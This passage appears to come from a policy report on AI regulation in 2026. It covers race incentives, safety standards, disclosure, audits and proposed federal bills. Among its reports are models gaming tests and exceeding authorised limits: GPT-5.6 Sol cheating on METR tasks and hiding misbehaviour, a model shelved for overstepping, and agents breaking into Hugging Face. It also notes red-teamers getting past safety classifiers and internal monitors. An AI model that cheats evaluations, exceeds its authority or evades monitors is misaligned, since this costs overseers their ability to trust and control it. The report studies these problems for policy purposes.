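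Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also offer a reason why AI companies might sincerely ask for regulation while racing. A company may keep racing even when it expects the race to do more harm than good, because a disaster would hurt it whether or not it took part. A rule that binds everyone would let it slow down without letting a competitor win.

### When a weak rule binds only one company

A rule can also fail because companies depend on each other. A hospital's AI assistant may combine a general model from one company with medical software from another, and the assistant's safety depends on both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a low safety standard for only the second company can make the final product less safe than having no standard.

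An example based on their simplest model shows why. Suppose Alder supplies Heron to a medical software firm. Each unit of safety in the finished product adds 4 to revenue, which the two companies split equally, and adding x units costs a company x². Without a rule, each company adds one unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each company earns 3 after costs.

Now a regulator requires the firm's product to reach a safety level of 1.6. Alder can stop working on safety, because the law forces the firm to supply all 1.6 units. Alder's profit rises to 3.2, the firm's falls to 0.64, and the product is less safe than before. Without the rule, Alder would have earned 2 by stopping, because the firm would have added only one unit.

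Standards for both companies can avoid the problem. If Alder must reach 1.2 before handing Heron over and the finished product must reach 2.4, each company earns about 3.4. The companies and the patients are better off, because each company benefits from safety work that the other would not otherwise do. This assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. The companies would have less reason to welcome the standards if the harms fell on strangers, as in a cyberattack on someone else's network.

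A duty to disclose could shift work in the same way as a safety standard. If only the medical firm had to publish test results, Alder could do less testing and rely on that firm to find Heron's faults. The American state laws avoid this mistake by placing their duties on the developer of the general model. In one of Laufer and colleagues' numerical examples, a standard for the general developer alone slightly improved all three products built on its model, while a standard for the specialists alone made two of the three less safe.

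### What companies have done under pressure

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Qi quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

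Qi calls this direct confirmation of the theory that competition defeats voluntary promises. The decision is what the theory predicts, and Anthropic's stated reason matches the theory too. But it is one decision by one company, and the models don't fully support Kaplan's argument. In Gan's scenario, a single company that slows down reduces the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, but gives up nearly all its chance of the prize.

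Other policies retain their commitments but allow exceptions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's earlier policy contained a similar clause.

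These clauses could discourage a rival from cutting its safeguards, because it would gain less of an advantage if others followed. They could also let the least careful developer set the level of safeguards for everyone else. Either way, companies need to know what safeguards their rivals have, or they may lower their own in response to a rumour. A law requiring developers to publish their safeguards would help, but SB 53 wouldn't stop a company from relaxing them, since it lets developers change their frameworks.

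However, OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that the company cares about more than being first. It had planned to release the model to the public in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI changed its plans because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

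Competition may have made it easier for OpenAI to shelve the successor to GPT-6 Astra than to promise a pause. The company was already selling Astra, so it could delay the successor without leaving the market. A model that exceeds its instructions can also harm the customers who use it, and OpenAI would bear much of that cost through lost business and lawsuits. The incentive to wait is weaker when a model works well for its users and the harm falls on other people. Shelving a release doesn't by itself stop a company from developing the next model.

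### Rivals outside the rule

A government can delay the companies it regulates without delaying their foreign competitors. Even foreign companies covered by the EU's AI Act can release a model elsewhere first. A developer that publishes its model's weights may have no customers for a regulator to cut off. The US controls on Fable 5, for example, did not apply to the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws.

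Open-weight models limit how long a staged release is useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Once attackers can download an equally good model, holding back the closed one delays only defenders without early access.

If open models lag by the same four months (about 17 weeks) in hacking ability, an equally good open model would appear after the 12-week early-access period that *The Oracle's Gambit* favoured for a single flaw, but before the end of the 24-week period it favoured for two. The gap for hacking could be larger or smaller than the general estimate. Staging might also lengthen it, because some developers train their models on the outputs of better ones and can't do so while those models are unavailable.

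Foreign competition is a stronger objection to a long delay than to disclosure. Publishing a test score takes a company little time, though it might encourage a foreign rival to spend more. A year's delay could let a foreign rival overtake the company. Gan's common rule, under which the three companies take 69 months instead of 18, leaves out foreign rivals.

### Can companies agree on timing themselves?

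Alder and Birch might try to solve their problem by agreeing that neither will release a new model before January. Their customers would have to keep using older models, perhaps at higher prices than if the companies had competed. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent such agreements. American courts usually rule a plain agreement between competitors to restrict output illegal without asking whether it had good effects.

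An agreement about safety may get more lenient treatment. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance that places some joint research ventures and standard-setting activities under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harm to competition. A shared test for dangerous capabilities looks more like a standard than a shared release date does. It is much less clear how a court would treat an agreement to stop development whenever a model failed the test.

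Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies even from agreements that would be legal. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Felstead lists several kinds that companies might want, such as testing each other's models or agreeing to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold, and proposes new guidance and legislation to protect them.

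Disclosure between rivals also carries some antitrust risk. If Alder privately tells Birch when it plans to release Heron and at what price, the two could use the information to avoid competing. A public report on what Heron can do is safer because customers and regulators can see it, and it needn't include business plans.

A government that wants companies to wait can avoid much of this difficulty by ordering each of them to do so. Alder and Birch would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other. The order would still restrict competition, so the government would need to judge for itself whether the extra safety outweighed the harm to customers, because companies that profit from the delay would be poor judges of that.

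## Can regulators check what developers report?

Regulators can check some of what developers report, but usually only with access developers have agreed to give. Even an honest report can mislead, because the same model can get very different scores depending on the test setup. Auditors, evaluators working inside companies and government testers can each catch some errors, but no current audit method can rule out serious deception by a company.

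### One model, several scores

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR counted cheating attempts.

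ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

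| Model and test | Testers' choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's software tasks | Count cheating as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's software tasks | Discard attempts that involved cheating | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's software tasks | Count cheating as success | Over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness, low reasoning effort | 17.5% |
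| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Provider Adapter, high reasoning effort | 99.9% |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest of METR's three estimates is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, but METR considered none of them robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, partly because of benchmark scores from OpenAI, so even the outside evaluator relied on the developer's figures.

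The right way to count a model's cheating depends on what someone wants to know. A customer who wants working software should count it as failure. A regulator worried about models that get around restrictions might learn more from how often the cheating worked.

Both of Astra's best scores are useful too. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so it is better for comparing them. The adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, so it gives a better idea of what Astra can do in practice. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them. Without the labels, people can end up comparing scores from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard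 harness.

### What would a disclosure rule have to specify?

If a rule required Alder to report only Heron's "capability level", Alder could choose among several honest answers. The rule would have to require Alder to name the test and describe Heron's tools and harness, the number of attempts, and the time and computing power allowed for each. The rule should also cover elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the best performance out of a model, for example by trying different prompts. The report would also have to identify the version of the model tested. METR, for instance, had access to both the final version of Sol and one without guardrails.

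Alder should also report the uncertainty. Seven successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. In the cyberattack exercise described earlier, Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in six. More attempts would reduce the uncertainty but cost more. ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, which a regulator could afford for a few important tests but not for hundreds.

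Writing particular tests into a statute would be a mistake. Astra has almost reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3, and a test that every new model passes can't show which of them is more capable. A legislature could instead specify what developers must disclose about test conditions in every report and let an agency update the tests.

### Why a developer might report too little or too much

A high score can oblige a company to add safeguards or draw officials' attention, so Alder may prefer a low one. It could give Heron two attempts instead of ten, or a basic harness, and still report the result accurately. A ban on false statements, such as the one in SB 53, would be hard to apply to a test that was merely weak.

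Alder might also avoid running a test whose result it would have to disclose. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that pressure to publish can discourage companies from looking closely at their own practices.

In other situations a company wants to look strong, perhaps to win customers or discourage a rival. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long histories raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. It recommended that people rely on tests with these settings when comparing models. OpenAI had a good technical reason, since its own products use these settings, but the advice also favoured its models.

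Companies can overstate safety as well as capability. OpenAI reported that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a new test of how models handle difficult or impossible tasks. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. OpenAI built the test, so an outsider would need access to the test and both models to confirm the result. As with any test, the result could also be misleading if the model realised it was being tested.

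Charnock and colleagues think developers have weak incentives to mislead, because the safety frameworks developers publish create a record that officials can use if a claim later proves false. This argument is more convincing for released models, which thousands of people can test, than for models that are never released.

### What California can verify

Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports this approach because companies have much of the expertise and legislators still know too little about the risks to write detailed rules. It warns that much depends on early decisions, such as how detailed the companies' frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. It also argues that California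 needs a stronger evaluation system and must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

So far, California's SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), published before the law took effect, that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the law as providing only "disclosure of intent". That slightly understates the law, since large developers must also summarise the results of their risk assessments. But SB 53 doesn't directly require outside evaluation, so the state has no routine way to find out whether a summary is wrong.

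California has since begun to regulate the auditors who might check developers' reports. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

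Newsom then issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether frontier companies should have to accept evaluators inside their offices and whether the state should define an adequate audit (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

### Auditors, embedded evaluators and government testers

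| Who checks | Access | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Company records, staff and systems, as far as the contract or law allows | The company usually pays | Few qualified firms; findings go out of date quickly |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal models and safeguards while staff are using them | Depends on who pays and who controls publication | Needs skilled people at every company |
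| Government tester | Voluntary agreements in the United States; legal powers in the EU | No payment from the company, but possible political pressure | Small expert staff |

The confidence an audit gives depends on what the auditor sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. They could rule out significant deception only at the fourth, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. A regulator that required audits today could catch careless reporting and some dishonesty, but it couldn't be sure of catching a company determined to hide something.

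Audits also go out of date. A company can change a model or its safeguards the week after an audit, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding remains valid. An annual audit like the one Illinois will require is better suited to slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, than to the capabilities of its latest model.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an outside tester still depends on the developer. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and answered questions about safety. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post. METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. It said the public should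 not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR also explained why testing a finished model isn't enough. Sol's cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour were fairly obvious, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If evaluators saw less misbehaviour in a later model, it might be safer, or it might have learned to avoid detection. To tell which, they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

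An embedded evaluator could have that access. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A test score for the model would not have revealed them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. But the companies gave this access voluntarily, and a company that can end an evaluator's access has some influence over what the evaluator publishes. A law could weaken that influence by guaranteeing access and the right to report to a regulator. It would be harder to keep an evaluator who works beside Alder's staff every day from gradually adopting their assumptions.

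Government testers don't depend on developers for income. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American AI institutes non-public versions of the classifiers that protect their models. The testers found ways to get past the classifiers, and the companies used those findings to strengthen them. But testers without legal powers have to stay on good terms with the companies. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that a company may withhold information if an institute can't demand it or doesn't know what to ask for. Governments can also keep their own work from the public, as the United States has done with its testing framework.

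All three kinds of checker need people with the same rare skills, and AI companies want to hire those people too. After working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer joined Anthropic, another joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, and an adviser joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but they are also why California restricts which former employees can audit a company.

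A regulator with a small staff could repeat a random sample of the tests that companies report. This would discourage misreporting only if the penalty were large enough. If a regulator repeated one test in ten and always recognised a misleading result, a company that misreported one test would have a 10% chance of being caught. With California's maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. With the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover, it would be at most $6 million for a company with Alder's turnover of $2 billion.

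### When a release changes the rules

Even a perfectly informed regulator can make a decision that someone exploits. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) show how releasing a model that nobody uses can change the rules in one side's favour. They call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect.

In one study, Alice and Bob each choose an AI model to deal with the other on their behalf. A regulator sets the rules, such as whether the models may exchange messages and how many rounds they get, to make the outcome as fair or efficient as possible. In one example, Alice and Bob divide a sum of money and choose among four models. The regulator picks the fairest rules, under which Alice gets 0.49, Bob gets 0.50, and the fairness score is 1.00.

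Alice then releases a fifth model. Under the existing rules she would use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules under which fairness is 0.990 and neither side wants the new model. But Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46. The new model helped Alice only because she would have used it if the regulator had done nothing.

To see how often this might happen, Shapira and colleagues used an existing set of about 80,000 simulated games among 13 language models. The games covered bargaining over a sum of money, trade between a buyer and a seller, and a seller's attempts to persuade a buyer. They took every possible group of two to 12 models, added each missing model in turn, and calculated what the players and the regulator would do. This gave 53,079 comparisons for each combination of game type and regulator's goal. In many of them, one player gained while the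 other lost. Up to about three in ten of those cases were Poisoned Apples.

Allowing the regulator to ban one model made the effect more common. In bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, the share rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. A release could shift the regulator's choice in more ways, because the regulator might respond to a new model by banning a different one and changing the rules. The effect eventually became rarer as the regulator gained the power to ban more models.

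The study's setup differs greatly from real AI regulation. Its regulator knows how every pair of models would perform under every set of rules and can rewrite the rules after each release, while real rules take months or years to change. The study calculated the effect of every possible release, but no company chose a release to gain an advantage. The figures therefore show how often a company could gain an advantage this way in these games, not how often a company would do so. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also old by late 2026.

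A rule on staged release could still have a similar weakness. Suppose a regulator requires Alder to give defenders early access to Heron, but lets it skip this stage once an equally capable model is available to everyone. Someone who wanted to end the stage could publish such a model, and Alder could then skip the stage even if nobody used the new model. The regulator would also have to check that the new model was as capable as Heron, and the result would depend on how it tested them.

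### What disclosure gives away

If a regulator published a report in full, many more people could check it, but rivals and attackers would read it too. Charnock and colleagues warn that details about internal models could reveal a new training run long before release. If Alder reported that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, Birch might feel pressure to do the same. A description of Alder's safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them.

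Some tests are dangerous to publish. Thurnherr explains that the methods evaluators use to draw out a harmful ability can help someone else do the same. Results can also lead attackers or competitors to promising research they would have overlooked. Her proposal concerns what the British and American institutes should share with their foreign counterparts, but it could also guide a regulator. She would share standards and definitions freely, and decide case by case whether to share detailed methods and results from released models. She would normally keep results from unreleased models within a smaller circle, although these could give outsiders the earliest warning.

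Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. Their priorities for disclosure include how internal models differ from public ones and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They suggest that companies publish a summary and send the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Independent researchers then couldn't compare the summary with the details or look for mistakes that the regulator had missed. The regulator's files would also become a target for thieves. Inspectors could reduce that danger by reading the most sensitive records at the company, but it would be harder for them to return to the evidence later.

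A regulator could also publish only combined figures, but this works poorly when there are few companies. Suppose it announces that Alder's and Birch's best models succeed in an average of 45% of attempts at a cyberattack test. Birch knows its own model succeeds in 20%, so it can work out that Alder's model, Heron, succeeds in 70%. With ten companies, the average would protect Alder better, but it could hide the danger. If Heron scored 70% and the other nine models scored 10% each, the published average would be 16%.

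## What mandates are proposed, and what are the arguments for and against them?

By December 2026, Congress had passed no law that makes AI developers disclose what their models can do or release them in stages. The main proposals would require disclosure, testing or both. They differ in who receives the information, when, and whether anyone can stop a release. They mostly let the developer decide the order in which people get access to a model.

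### Federal testing without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes that the federal testing body, CAISI, evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards. It could recommend changes but not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it because of staffing, hardware or "other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. The evaluation requirement would take effect only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff.

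A test before public release comes late if staff have already used the model for months. OpenAI therefore also proposes that CAISI-certified organisations periodically assess internal deployment and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The proposal would have Congress override state laws on the same risks.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, examined the plan clause by clause in a commentary with the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). She argues that a test is closer to advice than to a gate if the tester can't withhold permission. She thinks publicity and lawsuits could discipline developers well enough for most risks, but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo the damage.

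Khan also warns that Congress could override state laws such as SB 53 before a federal system is working. Overriding them would take a single vote, while test methods and qualified assessors will take years to develop.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading companies. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that unions, consumer groups and House Democrats objected. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll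 Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among the co-sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the Secretary found "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would cover even models that nobody outside the company has used.

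In late November, Obernolte still hoped to pass the bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). But Trahan was already rewriting it and might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal law, and would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will have only 56 of the 60 Senate votes usually needed to end debate, and President Trump could veto the bill.

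A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and report certain incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown and seek up to $20 million a day from a company that defied an emergency order. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. As written, the bill probably wouldn't have covered the break-in, which began during a test with an unreleased model, because it applies to systems offered to outsiders and to incidents outside structured testing.

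*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, concluded that shutdown powers were losing support. It found that newer state bills had dropped the shutdown duty in California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and that legislatures had passed only modest bills close to existing industry practice. The analysis ended in June, before the break-in became public. Both July bills brought shutdown powers back, but neither has passed, so CSIS may still be right about what can become law.

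### Drafts from Anthropic, Dean Ball and an advocacy group

In June, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would give officials less freedom than that. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model could soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). No other federal agency could suspend the model. Anthropic has an interest in these limits, since the government forced it to withdraw two models in June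 without going to court.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators would review each developer and report imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. AI companies might pay the evaluators, and Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticises this as a conflict of interest.

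A lighter draft by the policy analyst Dean Ball, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), would require developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research in the past three years to publish a safety framework. The framework would have to explain how access to a model widens as its safeguards are shown to be ready. This is the closest any of these drafts comes to mandatory staging, though the developer would still choose the stages.

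One clause in Ball's draft could lead to earlier disclosure by treating the first time a model reaches one of its developer's own danger thresholds as a "critical safety incident". The developer would have to commit, in its framework, to reporting such incidents outside the company within a set time. If Heron's network test in March crossed Alder's threshold, Alder would have to report it then, which no law in force requires. However, the draft would also bar states from imposing new disclosure duties on developers for three years.

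In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that criticised SB 53, proposes binding federal safety standards for each developer's framework, so companies could no longer choose all their own thresholds. In October, the group added a proposal to make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, described this as a way to give Washington a closer look at that work. Birch would be as interested in these reports as officials would, so they could intensify the race unless the government kept them confidential.

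| Proposal | Who receives information | When | Who could stop a release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, then the public | Before public release, with periodic assessments | Only the developer | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The public, auditors and federal officials | Throughout, with incident reports | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Before the House; Trahan is rewriting it |
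| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Within 15 days of an incident | Homeland Security, after an incident | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The public, evaluators and the Commerce Department | With new models and during regular reviews | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |
| Ball's draft statute | Mainly the public | When the framework changes or a model crosses a threshold | Only the developer, under its own criteria | Model text, not law |
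| Americans for Responsible Innovation's October framework | The federal government | While AI helps to develop new models | Not a release rule | Advocacy proposal |

### Voluntary pacing and the White House Accord

Amodei called for voluntary action too because laws take time to pass. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He didn't propose a halt. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

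1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether it follows its own safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

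Anthropic adopted the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but suggested that companies could keep improving models internally while delaying the public release of new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Neither Altman nor Musk promised to limit his company's speed.

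In November, Amodei followed up with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low. He argued that by racing, the company encourages others to race, even if it also encourages them to copy its better practices.

The AI Futures Project's work on pacing, which Gan drew on, concerns the period when AI takes over AI research. A rule about public release would barely affect a race during that period, because much of the danger comes from models that companies use internally. Congress had not enacted any pacing rule by December. The closest bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, was introduced in September and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

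On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that they had agreed to police themselves through measures including internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is not legally enforceable. A company that broke its promise might still face legal trouble if it falsely claimed to have kept it. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that misrepresent the safety of their AI systems.

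### The case for a mandate

The broadest argument for mandates is that people outside the AI companies bear much of the harm. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares AI companies to carmakers, banks and drug companies, which all have to follow federal rules. The comparison supports some public control over dangerous models, but it doesn't show whether that control should be a disclosure duty, a safety standard or liability for damage.

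A mandate could also protect careful companies from losing to faster competitors. Amodei worries about a commercial race to the bottom, and OpenAI says that no single company should decide the pace of AI progress. In Gan's model, a company that adopted the slower pace alone gave up nearly all its chance of winning. A rule for every developer would reduce that disadvantage, but only if it covered the work that companies want to cut. If the law only made two competitors publish the same report, they could still race just as hard to finish their next models.

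The third argument is that companies may keep quiet when outsiders most need to know. CNA reports that under current federal law, a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public. Anthropic and OpenAI publish a great deal, but they can change their policies. Some conservatives also call for disclosure. America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* argues that policymakers deserve to know what national security capabilities AI systems have. This argument supports reporting those capabilities to the government even if publishing the report would be unsafe.

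### The case against, and the replies

The most common objection to mandates is that they would delay releases. David Sacks and others in the industry opposed the longer federal review in an early draft of Executive Order 14409, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The best reply is Sacks's own point that companies can complete a short review while they prepare for release. This reply works for a 30-day test with a firm deadline but is weaker for a review that officials can extend.

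A mandate could also favour established companies. Khan describes audits and tests as a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it became good enough to compete with the leaders. A high threshold would exempt small firms. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation to cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn $500 million from AI. A company just above the threshold would still pay proportionally more than Google. The government could reduce that burden by paying for the tests.

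*Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump postponed signing an earlier version of the executive order because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead over foreign rivals. Amodei would limit that danger by restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft. This might preserve the lead, but it would also make an agreement with Beijing harder. China's Global Times described his plan as an attempt to keep American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump's objection has less force against a confidential report to officials, which needn't delay a release.

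Ball objects to licensing more generally. He would rely mainly on lawsuits, because courts can apply duties of reasonable care to new technology while fixed rules go out of date. Lawsuits can also compensate victims without requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model. But after a catastrophe, a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets, and victims may struggle to prove which model an attacker used. Compulsory test records could help courts by showing what the developer knew. Ball accepts some disclosure too, since his draft includes published frameworks.

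Critics of arbitrary power can point to the government's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but that happened without a mandate. Lieu said it was embarrassing that the Commerce Department had to fall back on an export law, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). A statute with published criteria and a right to appeal could restrain officials better than the old powers do, if it also limited the use of those powers. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked Trump to publish the secret review framework. A proposal in Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would add independent assessment and published criteria for choosing the partners who get models early.

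The government may also lack the people to run a good test. The House bill would give CAISI about $100 million a year. Khan thinks the tests would be fairly cheap to run and that competing with AI companies for experts would be harder. No agreed tests exist for recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and even definitions can take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents count. Khan's best reply to the staffing problem is that only about five companies build frontier models, so government experts could test those models without a large private industry of assessors.

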